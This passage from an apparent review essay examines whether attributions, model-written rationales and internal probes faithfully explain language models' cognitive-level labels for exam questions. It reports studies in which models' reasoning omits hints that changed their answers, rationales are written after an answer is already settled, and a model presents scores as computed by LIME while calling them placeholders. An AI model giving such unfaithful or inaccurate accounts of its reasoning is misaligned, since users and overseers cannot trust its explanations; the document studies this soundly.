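Specificity is the chance of accepting the first account when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true, each for the least favorable model. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit, so in the worst case the scores are no better than a coin flip.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behavior near the input and any attribution, there is a model with both. Their proof uses the fact that a complete score depends on the model's behavior all the way from the baseline to the input. A flexible network can be adjusted far from the input, which changes the score without affecting the model's behavior nearby.

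The theorem assumes inputs that vary continuously, and Bilodeau and colleagues say it can be extended to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. A phrase that is either present or absent has only two, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to the table above, although the same problem occurs there. The theorem is also a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable on the networks people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, but not on language models. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method did well on images.

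Their remedy is to define the question and then run the model on enough changed inputs to answer it. This can take many runs. In one of their examples, a guarantee for ten features takes roughly 20,000. But an exam question is short, and a lecturer usually has only a few changes in mind, such as changing the verb or removing the chapter phrase. Four runs produced the whole table for the stacks item, and the table is more informative than any summary of it. I think the theorem's most important lesson for checking levels is that when an edit is easy to try, there is little reason to infer its effect from a score.

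### Testing an attribution method

Defenders of attribution don't ask anyone to take the scores on trust, and they have developed several tests. Two of the most common came into wide use with ERASER, a benchmark from 2020. *Comprehensiveness* measures how far the score drops when the top-ranked words are removed, and *sufficiency* measures how far it drops when only those words are kept:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \text{ without the top words})$$
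$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(\text{top words only})$$

A good attribution should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. If the verb is the top-ranked part of the stacks item, comprehensiveness is 0.50 and sufficiency is 0.02, so the attribution passes easily. But these are the same two occlusion scores. Tests based on removing words favor methods based on removing words, and they share the problem of unnatural inputs.

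They are still used on current models. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) applies the same two ideas to models with up to 32 billion parameters. Models that write text pose a further problem. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) reports that removing an important sentence may change little, because the model can fill in plausible text from memory.

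A newer version of the tests hides words at random, keeping each word with a probability equal to its attribution score. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that a method can look good at finding sufficient words just by giving every word a high score, because this keeps most of the text and the model's output hardly changes. They rescaled the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. On Llama and Mistral models, their own gradient-based method then did well on comprehensiveness, but no method was consistently best on sufficiency.

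Which method performs best also depends on the test. Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models*, compared six methods on BERT and four related models. LIME agreed best with the words people had marked as important, while attention weights were the most stable when the input changed slightly. Neither result shows that a method is faithful, because agreement with people measures plausibility and a stable method can still be wrong.

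*Randomization checks* are a less demanding test. The tester replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers and computes the attribution again. If the highlights look much the same, they can't depend on what the model learned. A method that fails is unsuitable for explaining a classifier, but passing is only a minimum requirement.

The most convincing test is to plant a shortcut whose influence is known. Bastings and colleagues added 20 percent more examples to collections of film reviews and online comments. The added examples contained made-up tokens that determined the label. In the simplest version, one token always meant "negative" and another always meant "positive". In the harder versions, a token counted only if a second token was also present, or the order of two tokens decided the label.

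They then confirmed that the models had learned the shortcut. On test examples where only the planted tokens predicted the label, models trained on data with the shortcut were right nearly 100 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for models trained on the original data. An attribution method should therefore rank the planted tokens first. The table gives the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top for BERT, on film reviews of about 20 tokens, not much longer than an exam question.

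| Method | One token | Token plus context | Order of two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, by overall size | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, by average | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 versions | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The first two rows use the same gradients and differ only in how they reduce a token's list of numbers to a single score. The baseline mattered just as much. On longer reviews with the one-token shortcut, integrated gradients found 99 percent of the planted tokens with a mask token as the baseline, but 28 percent with a padding token. The ranking also didn't carry over to other models. On an LSTM, an older type of network, gradient times input found every planted token in the one-token version, and the result for gradient size dropped to about 0.5 on the two harder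 shortcuts.

BERT and LSTMs are old models, but small relatives of BERT still serve as Bloom classifiers, so these results are still relevant here. They support the defenders by showing that a well-chosen method can find a simple word-based shortcut almost every time. They also show that a method must be tested on the model in question before anyone can assume it will do this. An institution could run the same test on its own classifier by planting a meaningless token in some of the "Analyze" questions, training a copy of the classifier, and checking whether the method highlights the token. The best-performing method in the table uses the size of the gradient, which is never negative, so it can't show whether a phrase pushed the classifier toward "Analyze" or away from it.

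### Whether people notice a shortcut

The researchers in these tests knew what to look for, but a lecturer who reviews highlights often doesn't. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation with image classifiers. They trained some models to rely on an irrelevant feature, such as a hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray, and then tested whether explanations would reveal the problem.

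In one part of the study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some had been warned about possible shortcuts. Without an explanation, the median rating for a faulty model was 4. Highlights lowered it to 3, whether or not people had been warned. So the highlights made people somewhat more cautious, but didn't lead them to reject the model. The median fell to 2 only when people who knew about the shortcut saw an explanation based on named concepts.

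The maps themselves marked a visible tag when it was in the image and the model relied on it, but they also tended to mark it when the model did not rely on it, which would cause false alarms. They were poor at revealing a blurred background, which is much less noticeable than a tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may be able to reveal unknown shortcuts.

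These were images, and reading a highlighted sentence may well be easier. Lecturers also know that verbs are a likely shortcut. But exam questions can contain shortcuts that are at least as hard to notice as a blurred background. If a classifier relies partly on the length of a question, no single word can be highlighted to show this, and a reviewer could study the display for a long time without suspecting anything.

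### Results on large language models

The most direct recent evidence on larger models comes from Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*. They collected mistakes that language models made on standard benchmarks, located the first wrong token in each answer, and asked why the model produced it instead of a token that would have led to a correct answer. Their method, a form of *layer-wise relevance propagation*, takes the difference between the model's raw scores for the two tokens and traces it back through the network, layer by layer, to the words of the prompt.

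One of their examples resembles the stacks item. A small model, Qwen3-0.6B, was told to write a travel plan in Shakespearean style without commas, and soon wrote a comma. The attribution showed that the word "commas" in the instruction had hardly counted against writing one, whereas it clearly counted against it in a larger model from the same family. Giving too little weight to relevant words was the most common pattern among the mistakes Tan and colleagues could explain, so the neglected words were often more informative than the highlighted ones.

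Another test checked whether the top-ranked words affected the model's answers. Across 60 mistakes, masking an average of 1.7 of these tokens always turned the model away from its wrong choice. With a plain gradient method, it took an average of 3.7 tokens, and the model still kept its wrong choice in 3 percent of cases. This is good evidence that attribution can find words that influence a language model's answer.

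Identifying the words that influenced an answer did not always explain the mistake. Of 57 mistakes in following instructions, writing code and solving mathematics problems, 23 (about 40 percent) could not be explained from the input attribution. Mistakes in mathematics were the hardest to explain, and many remained unexplained even after the researchers traced the influence through the model's layers.

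The real share of unexplained mistakes may be higher, because Tan and colleagues analyzed only cases with a clear alternative token, which made up 17 to 41 percent of the mistakes on each benchmark. Deciding whether a map explained a mistake also took judgment. Two annotators agreed on 47 to 71 percent of cases before they discussed their criteria, and on 88 percent of the coding cases afterward. Lecturers who review highlights without such a discussion would probably disagree at least as often as the annotators did at first. All the models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to the much larger models that many lecturers use.

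The contrastive question itself would suit Bloom levels well. An ordinary attribution explains why "Analyze" got a high score, but a lecturer who has doubts about the stacks item wants to know why the classifier chose "Analyze" over "Remember". A contrastive attribution would leave out words that raise both scores equally and make it easier to spot a chapter phrase that should favor "Remember" but doesn't.

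Other work suggests caution about reading much into a single word. In *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) gave four language models pairs of sentences that differ in one or a few decisive words, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". On two grammar tasks, at most half of the change in the models' predictions came from those words. Some spread is natural, since a changed word also affects what a model expects next, but the result means that influence can be scattered even when the right answer depends on one word.

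The direction of an influence may be harder to establish than its size. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to features inside a language model, then altered those features and measured the effects. The scores correlated with the size of the effects at only 0.26 to 0.28 and had no reliable relation to their direction. Words may behave differently from internal features, but a certificate for "Analyze" depends on direction, because a word that counted against the label is not evidence for it.

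Large language models often write out some reasoning before they name a level, so the item also influences the label through that reasoning. An attribution computed only for the label may give most of the credit to the model's own words. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces the influence back through the generated text to the prompt. On Llama and Qwen models with 8 billion parameters, this did better than a simpler method in all 40 comparisons, by 11 percent on average. For the stacks item, such a trace could show that "Compare" led the model to write about "relating properties", and that this phrase led to "Analyze". It would not show whether the model's sentence was a good account of its decision.

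## What self-written rationales can and cannot show

A rationale can describe how words relate to each other, while a highlight can only mark them. For example, a rationale can state that the stacks item calls for analysis unless the table in chapter 3 already lists the differences. This makes it more useful than a highlight if it is faithful, and more misleading if it isn't. A rationale could have affected the label only if the model wrote the rationale first.

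### Reasons before or after the label

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, including the model's own words. If a prompt asks for the label first, the model writes "Analyze", for example, before it writes the rationale. The rationale therefore can't have influenced the label and can only explain it after the fact.

If the prompt asks for the rationale before the label, the model uses the rationale as part of its input when it produces the label. A model that has just written "the student only has to reproduce the table" is more likely to continue with "Remember". A lecturer who wants the rationale to have a chance of influencing the label should therefore ask for it first. Even then, the model may lean toward "Analyze" as soon as it reads "Compare" and then write reasons to match.

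When a lecturer asks a model to generate an analysis question, the question is labeled "Analyze" because the lecturer requested that level. The model's rationale can explain how the question might call for analysis, but it can't explain how the model chose the level, because the model didn't choose it.

### Answers that precede the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for answers that a model has in effect settled before it writes any reasons. They gave five small models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters) questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and asked for step-by-step reasoning. They recorded each model's internal activity at the last token before the reasoning began. Then they subtracted the average activity for questions that the model went on to answer "no" from the average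 for those it answered "yes":

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

For a new question, they measured how closely the activity pointed in the direction $w$ and used this to predict the answer. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a random "yes" question scores higher than a random "no" question, so guessing would give 0.5. AUC was above 0.9 on most tasks and almost 1 for spotting anachronisms. It was only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where written reasoning also improved accuracy most. This suggests that on that task the models were working out more of the answer as they wrote.

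Reasoning can still change an answer that a model reached early. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20 percent of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they replaced it with reasoning that contained a mistake pointing to the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms.

They also added $w$, or its opposite, to the model's activity while it was writing. This often flipped the answer, and the reasoning then went wrong in two ways. Sometimes the model invented a premise, for example that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Sometimes it stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them, much as a rationale might describe recall and then conclude "Analyze". A lecturer could notice the second failure without special tools, but the first is harder to spot if the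 invented premise is about a textbook the lecturer doesn't know well. They kept altering the activity while the model wrote its final answer, so the experiment doesn't prove that the early answer caused the later one.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, report a similar pattern in reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before they answer. The models had to decide whether to call an external tool. In some cases a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could detect the decision before the first word of reasoning. Pushing that activity toward the opposite decision flipped between 7 and 79 percent of decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning often justified the new choice.

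How early a reasoning model settles on an answer seems to depend on the question. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of predicting two large models' final answers partway through their reasoning: a probe on the model's internal activations, and another language model reading the text so far. On exam questions that mostly needed recall, the probe could predict the final answer well before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, predictions from the probe and the text improved at more similar rates, especially for DeepSeek-R1.

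In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off three models' reasoning after each sentence and forced the models to answer. Typically, a model went from no clear answer to its final one within a single sentence, which on average was nearer the middle of the reasoning than the end. In one model, changing a fifth of the numbers before that sentence left the answer unchanged in only 61 percent of runs, compared with 95 percent for the same change after it. The text after that sentence still contained plenty of apparent rechecking. Scalena and colleagues excluded questions that the models could answer correctly without reasoning, so we can't use their figures to estimate how often the reasoning was unnecessary from the start.

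None of these experiments involved cognitive levels. Labeling the stacks item seems closer to the recall questions, since a model that has seen "compare" next to "Analyze" in many verb lists needs no intermediate steps to choose that label. Working out what the table leaves for a student to do is closer to logical deduction, and written reasoning might matter more if the model attempts that task.

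In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The car must be there, so one has to drive, but 194 of 210 replies recommended walking. The short distance was a surface cue, much like the verb in an exam question, and it outweighed the fact on which the answer depends. Longer reasoning barely helped. In one reply, the model considered that the car might already be near the car wash, then recommended walking anyway. Jo also found preliminary signs of "walk" in the model's activity before it wrote the answer. This result comes from one question and one small model, but a level classifier could fail in the same way, by mentioning the table in chapter 3 and then labeling the item as if the table didn't exist.

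### Hints that the explanation leaves out

Researchers can be sure that something influenced an answer if they introduced it themselves. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues planted cues in prompts, such as an answer that a supposed expert had suggested. The cues swayed the models, but the models' explanations didn't mention them. Lanham and colleagues instead cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, and found that the effect on the answer varied a great deal from task to task.

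Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, recounts this history and runs the hint test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without six types of hint, one of which suggested that the user favored a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint. Depending on the model, it did so in 39.7 to 89.9 percent of these cases. Chen and colleagues (2025) had found rates of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1, so low rates are common but not inevitable. In Young's tests, a model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did.

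Young also searched for keywords that acknowledge a hint. They appeared in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning traces but only about 28.6 percent of the final answers, which are what a lecturer normally reads. Young interprets the gap as suppression, though part of it may exist simply because a short answer leaves out most of what a long trace contains. The percentages also depend on the scoring method. In earlier work, Young scored the same 10,276 answers by three methods and got overall rates that differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points.

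A hint of this sort could easily reach a level classifier. If the software passes on the generator's intended level with the stacks item, the classifier may copy "Analyze" and write a rationale about the properties of data structures. An institution could check for this by attaching false levels to a few hundred items and counting how often the classifier's label matches the false level and how often the rationale mentions that level as a reason.

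A rationale that leaves out a hint is incomplete, but the reasons it gives may still be accurate. Someone who says they chose a car for its fuel consumption may be telling the truth even if a friend's recommendation also influenced them. The hint test therefore detects one important omission, but a lecturer can learn little from it about the stated reasons.

### Whether a model can know its own reasons

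In the position paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) make the more general argument, which they credit to Sarkar (2024), that a model produces an explanation by the same process as its answer and has no separate information about how it reached the answer. On this view, a rationale for "Analyze" is likely text, not a report on what happened inside the model. They add that asking for an explanation can change the answer, so a classifier may label some items differently when it also has to explain its labels.

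Herrewijnen and colleagues are almost as critical of the tests that researchers use to measure faithfulness. Most of these tests edit the input and check whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. But a language model may give different answers to the same prompt, so a change after an edit may be due to chance. Models can also react to a missing comma, so a new answer doesn't mean that the reason was important. Or the answer may stay the same because the model fills the gap from its own knowledge. Some models still assign a sentiment to a review after researchers remove every word that expresses one. Artificial edits can also provoke a refusal or contain patterns that the model exploits.

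These objections are good reasons to design the tests carefully. Repeating each run shows how much of the change is due to chance, and trivial edits such as deleting a comma show how sensitive the model is in general. Natural rewordings avoid broken sentences. The objections also weaken the case against rationales, because some of the evidence that rationales are unfaithful comes from tests that Herrewijnen and colleagues consider unsuitable.

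They propose treating a model's explanation as an argument for a person to evaluate. This suits level labels well, because a lecturer can often check the argument directly. Even an unfaithful rationale can prompt a lecturer to check the table in chapter 3, so they seem too strict here in insisting that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

### Explanations that help predict the next answer

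Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, think that hint tests will become less informative as models become harder to mislead. They propose testing whether reading a model's explanation makes someone better at predicting the model's answers to similar questions, as it should if the explanation reflects how the model decides. This test doesn't depend on misleading the model. Herrewijnen and colleagues mention the idea, known as *simulatability*, but set it aside as an offshoot of faithfulness and plausibility.

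In one task, a model reads a description of a patient, predicts whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. The researchers then pick a second patient who differs in one or two details, such as age or cholesterol. A different model, the predictor, guesses what the first model will answer for the second patient. It guesses once with only the first answer and again with the explanation as well. Finally, the first model answers the question about the second patient, and the researchers count the correct guesses.

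The *normalized simulatability gain* compares the predictor's accuracy with and without the explanation:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Suppose the predictor is right 70 percent of the time without explanations and 78 percent with them. The gain is (0.78 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.08 / 0.30, or about 0.27, which means the explanations eliminated a net 27 percent of the predictor's errors. A gain of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean that the explanations didn't help. If accuracy fell to 64 percent, the gain would be −0.20, meaning the explanations made the predictions worse.

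Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They took 1,000 pairs of similar questions from each of seven datasets: three medical, three on employment, income and bank marketing, and one of moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. Every model's gain, averaged over five predictors, was positive, ranging from 11 percent for the smallest Qwen model to 37 percent for a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters. Larger models did better within the Qwen family, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend with size.

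The design avoids several problems that Herrewijnen and colleagues raise. Outside the moral dilemmas, the second question came from the same dataset as the first, so nobody had to delete words or invent an unlikely patient. The researchers also ran two of the models repeatedly to see how random their behavior was. A predictor that always knew the most likely answer could have reached a gain of 78 percent for one model and 91 percent for the other. The actual gains were about 35 percent, so most of the shortfall had causes other than chance.

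One result complicates Young's finding about reasoning traces. For the Qwen models, predictions based on the explanation written for the user were better than those based on the trace, which was more than five times as long. Traces may contain more admissions, but a reader has to pick out the important ones. This result is mildly encouraging for lecturers, who usually see only the explanation.

The averages don't show how often individual explanations fail. For 5 to 15 percent of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, although some of the predictors might have guessed wrong anyway. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the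 men and women, it chose to swerve, although its explanation clearly implied that it would not.

The gain also depended heavily on the subject. It averaged 43 percent on diabetes but only 6 percent on the moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made prediction worse. Mayne and colleagues also tested two models on ordinary written questions about social stereotypes, with gains of 3 and 9 percent. An exam question is more like these than like a patient record with a fixed list of features. The low figures may be due more to the sensitive subject than to the format, but the gain from rationales for cognitive levels could still fall short of 30 percent.

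### A small advantage in explaining oneself

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, no matter which model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the average gains for the top three models in each family.

| Family | Gain with the model's own explanation | Gain with another model's explanation |
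|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage also appeared in the Gemma models, which write no separate reasoning trace that could have given them extra information.

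As the right-hand column shows, an outsider that knew only the question and the answer provided 88 to 95 percent of the gain. Part of the reason may be that predictors without an explanation expected too many changes. When the first model kept its answer, they wrongly predicted a change in 17 to 39 percent of cases, and explanations reduced this to 12 to 20 percent. A positive gain alone is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge. The difference between the two columns is better evidence, but that difference is small.

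This seems to contradict Herrewijnen and colleagues, who deny that models have access to their own decision process, but both could be right. In one example, GPT-5.2 predicted that an employee would leave and emphasized the employee's short time at the company. The same learned habits might make the model give weight to short tenure when it answers and mention it when it explains. If so, its explanations would predict its behavior better than another model's explanations would, even if it had no access to its own decision process.

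If that is the mechanism, it might work less well for cognitive levels. A model could write its rationale by quoting Bloom's definition of Analyze and, quite separately, choose its label by following the verb. It has no similar set of stock phrases to quote when predicting whether an employee will quit.

### Asking a model to point at the words

A model can also explain itself by listing the words that mattered, and this list can be compared directly with token attributions. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) makes this comparison for four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. The models judged film reviews, looked for signs of forced labor in news articles, and checked claims about climate change. Agreement between the models' lists and the words people chose was mostly moderate for English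 film reviews, where words such as "boring" are easy to find. It was much lower for climate claims, which often depend on how several statements fit together.

The researchers then masked the chosen words in the first two tasks. A model's preference for the correct answer often fell faster when they masked words the model had picked itself than when they masked words picked by people or gradient-based attribution methods. The attributions gave high scores to structural tokens, such as the beginning-of-text marker, and to names and publishers in the news articles. These tokens may influence the model, but a lecturer could learn little from them.

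The comparison isn't quite even, because the models only listed words without ranking them. Brandl and Eberle tested the listed words and masked the ones with the largest effect first. Masking the same words in random order had a noticeably weaker effect. The result shows that a model's list tends to contain influential words, but not that the model can identify the most influential ones.

*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) reached a less favorable conclusion. Entity resolution means deciding whether two database records describe the same thing, such as whether listings for a Nikon D850 and a Nikon D750 refer to the same camera. Three models, including ChatGPT-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, gave an answer, scored how much each part of the records influenced that answer, and proposed a change that would reverse it.

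The models' own scores were less faithful than those from methods that edit the records and observe the effect. The researchers removed the top-ranked parts step by step and measured the area under the curve of the remaining accuracy, where lower is better. The models' scores gave 0.13 to 0.32, while the editing methods stayed below 0.1. The models' proposed changes to whole fields, such as the product name, reversed the answer in 63 to 81 percent of cases, compared with 82 to 100 percent for the editing methods. The editing methods could be expected to do better, because they find their explanations with the kind of test the researchers used to judge them. One of them scored 100 percent because it keeps editing until the answer changes.

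The study's other results don't depend on that comparison. Claude and the small Llama model each often ranked the parts quite differently when the prompt changed, and ChatGPT-5 was only somewhat more consistent. With two of the three prompts, Claude's scores were also far less faithful when its answer was wrong. This would be a serious weakness in a certificate, because the explanation would be least reliable for items with the wrong label. Adding ten worked examples to the prompt removed most of this difference in faithfulness.

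Teofili and colleagues also asked the models how they had calculated the scores. ChatGPT-5 usually wrote that it had run LIME and quoted its formulas, but several times it called the values "illustrative placeholders". The Llama model named different methods for different records. Claude described a rule of thumb resembling LIME and wrote that it hadn't run the full procedure. A number in a rationale, such as "'Compare' contributed 80 percent", may therefore not come from any calculation.

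The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Brandl and Eberle compared the models with gradient-based methods and gave them credit for listing influential words in any order. Teofili and colleagues compared them with methods that edit the input, and relied on the scores the models assigned. A language model may be reasonably good at listing influential words but poor at scoring how influential each one is.

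Teofili and colleagues' hybrid method asks the model which parts of the input are important and then edits only those. It was almost as faithful as the full editing methods and used one to two orders of magnitude fewer tokens. For exam questions, a lecturer would need to add the phrase that should decide the level to the model's list. A model that ignores the phrase about chapter 3, for example, probably won't list it, so it would go untested.

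### Training a model to name the right word

Training may also improve a model's explanations. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) masked one word at a time (occlusion) to find the word in each text that most affected the model's answer. They then trained the model to name that word when asked for the most important one. In other versions, they trained it to mask the word, or to replace it so that the answer would change.

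An explanation counted as faithful if making the corresponding edit changed the model's answer. When a 7-billion-parameter model judged the sentiment of short posts, its one-word explanations passed this test 12 percent of the time before training and 30 percent afterward. Across two models, three tasks and three styles of explanation, 15 of 18 scores improved. Training in one style also tended to improve the others, which suggests that the models learned more than a format. Training on the correct answers to the tasks, without explanations, didn't have this effect.

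All but one of the scores remained below 50 percent, but the test is strict because often no single word can change the answer. Even the words found by trying every one passed only 30 to 34 percent of the time on the sentiment posts, so 30 percent after training is quite good. The models date from 2023, and newer ones might start from a higher level.

An institution could train a level classifier in the same way, using the words that most affect its labels. For the stacks item, the classifier would probably learn to write "I chose Analyze because of the word 'Compare'." Lecturers would find this less impressive than a rationale about the properties of data structures but much more useful, because it shows exactly what to check.

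### The prediction test on exam questions

All of these experiments used other classification tasks, from heart disease to camera listings. But the prediction test could work for cognitive levels with little change, because it requires a classifier, its rationales, and a set of items in two versions.

Suppose the classifier labels the stacks item "Analyze" and explains that students have to work out how the properties of the two structures relate. The table lists four altered versions of the item. The second column gives what a reader who believed the rationale would predict, and the last gives what a classifier would answer if it followed only the verb.

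| New version | Prediction from the rationale | Label from the verb alone |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how stacks and queues differ, as in the table in chapter 3. | Analyze | Understand |
| List the properties of stacks given in the table in chapter 3. | Remember | Remember |
| Compare stacks and queues by copying the differences from the table in chapter 3. | Remember | Analyze |
| Compare stacks and queues, using the separate descriptions in chapter 3. | Analyze | Analyze |

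Only the versions with "Explain" and "copying" can show that the rationale is unfaithful, because the two predictions are the same for the others. A test set therefore needs many items in which the verb and the task point to different levels. Lecturers should write these versions as questions they might set, so that the classifier doesn't react to odd wording.

The classifier would label each new version several times in fresh sessions to show how stable its answer is. Lecturers or another language model would guess each new version's label, first from the original item and its label, then with the rationale added. They would only have to predict the classifier's label, whereas the experts who checked AI tools' reasoning about mathematics tasks for Fox and colleagues had to agree on the correct level.

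A second round of guesses should use a rationale that a different model wrote for the same label. If it helped just as much, the classifier's own rationale would be a sensible commentary on the question, but not evidence of special knowledge of the decision. Results for changes of verb and changes of context are also worth reporting separately, because a rationale that mentions the verb could help with verb changes and be useless for context changes, which an average would hide.

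The test doesn't need to be very large. Suppose 400 items have one altered version each, the guesses are 70 percent accurate, and the rationale corrects 12 percent of them and spoils 4 percent. Accuracy would rise by 8 points to 78 percent, and the margin of error on that rise would be about 4 points. The gain would be 0.27, with a plausible range of roughly 0.14 to 0.39. With 40 items, the margin would be about 12 points, and the result could easily be due to chance.

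A high gain would be good evidence that the rationales reflect how the classifier behaves, but not that its labels are correct. A classifier that based every label on the verb, and cited the verb in its rationales, would also score very well on the test.

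## The case for looking at internal activity and reasoning traces

Editing a question shows how the change affects a classifier's label, and the prediction test shows whether its rationales help people anticipate the label. Neither shows what the model computes between receiving the question and producing the label. Some researchers therefore look for the cognitive level in the network's internal activations as it processes a question. Others assign a level to each step in the reasoning trace that a reasoning model writes while it answers.

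Internal activity and reasoning traces could provide evidence that highlights and rationales don't. If a network's activity differed between recall and analysis questions even when the questions used the same verb, that would be good evidence that the model detects the kind of thinking a question requires. And if a model answered a supposed analysis question by recalling a single fact, its reasoning trace might show this directly.

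### How a probe reads a level

A language model processes text in layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the *residual stream*, and every layer reads this list and adds something to it:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \text{what layer } l \text{ adds}$$

At the last token of a question, the list can hold information about the whole question, because each token draws on those before it. A *linear probe* multiplies each number in the list by a learned weight and adds up the results, once for each Bloom level $k$:

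$$\text{score}_k = w_k \cdot x + b_k$$

The probe predicts the level with the highest score. Researchers deliberately keep the probe this simple. It can only weigh the numbers it receives, so if it predicts well on new questions, the network must already hold the relevant information in an accessible form.

Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, trained such probes on four open models with 4 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek families. The models processed 1,128 questions, 188 at each Bloom level, without having to answer them. Raimondi and Gabbrielli recorded the residual stream at the last token after every layer. They trained a separate probe for each layer on 80 percent of the questions and tested it on the remaining 226 or so.

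Accuracy climbed over the first few layers, reached 90 percent near layer 5 in most of the models, and then stayed roughly level. An earlier version of the paper reported about 95 percent. Guessing would be right 17 percent of the time. Since the models have 32 to 36 layers, information about the level seems to be available early, well before the model writes anything.

To check whether the probe was only picking up the wording, Raimondi and Gabbrielli trained the same kind of classifier on the text alone. One version used TF-IDF, which counts the words in a question and gives more weight to rare ones, and got 73 percent right. Another used sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that summarize the meaning of a sentence, and got 62 percent. With 226 test questions, the margin of error is about 4 points for the probe and 6 for the word counts, so chance can't explain the gap between them.

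When the probe was wrong, it mostly confused neighboring levels, such as Analyze and Evaluate, though it also tended to confuse Apply with Create. It never took Remember for Create or the reverse. The two text classifiers' mistakes were more scattered. Raimondi and Gabbrielli conclude that the models encode something beyond wording that partly follows the order of the taxonomy.

They also measure, without a probe, the distance between the average activity for one level and the average for the next, which grows from layer to layer. This growth is weaker evidence than it seems, because every layer adds to the residual stream. The values in the stream therefore tend to get larger, and the distance between almost any two groups of questions would tend to grow too. Comparing the distance between levels with the spread of questions within each level would be more informative.

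### Where the labels came from

Whether the 90 percent result is strong evidence depends on the labels the probe learned to predict. Raimondi and Gabbrielli combined two collections of questions. One comes from *EduQG* (Hadifar, Bitew and colleagues, 2022), which gathered multiple-choice questions that educators had written for free online textbooks. Only 903 of these have a Bloom label, and 660 of those are Remember questions. Only 19 are Analyze questions and none are Evaluate or Create, probably because Hadifar and colleagues had removed mathematical, hypothetical and opinion questions.

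The other collection, from *Dataset of computer science course queries from students* (Uz Zaman, Islam and colleagues, 2024), contains 8,811 questions that 126 students at a university in Bangladesh asked during two computing courses.

Raimondi and Gabbrielli don't report how many questions each collection supplied at each level, but the published counts limit the possible numbers. The figures in this table are inferred from those counts, assuming the study used the EduQG labels unchanged.

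| Level | Questions in the probe study | Most that EduQG could supply | Fewest that came from the students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | 188 | 188 | 0 |
| Understand | 188 | 114 | 74 |
| Apply | 188 | 110 | 78 |
| Analyze | 188 | 19 | 169 |
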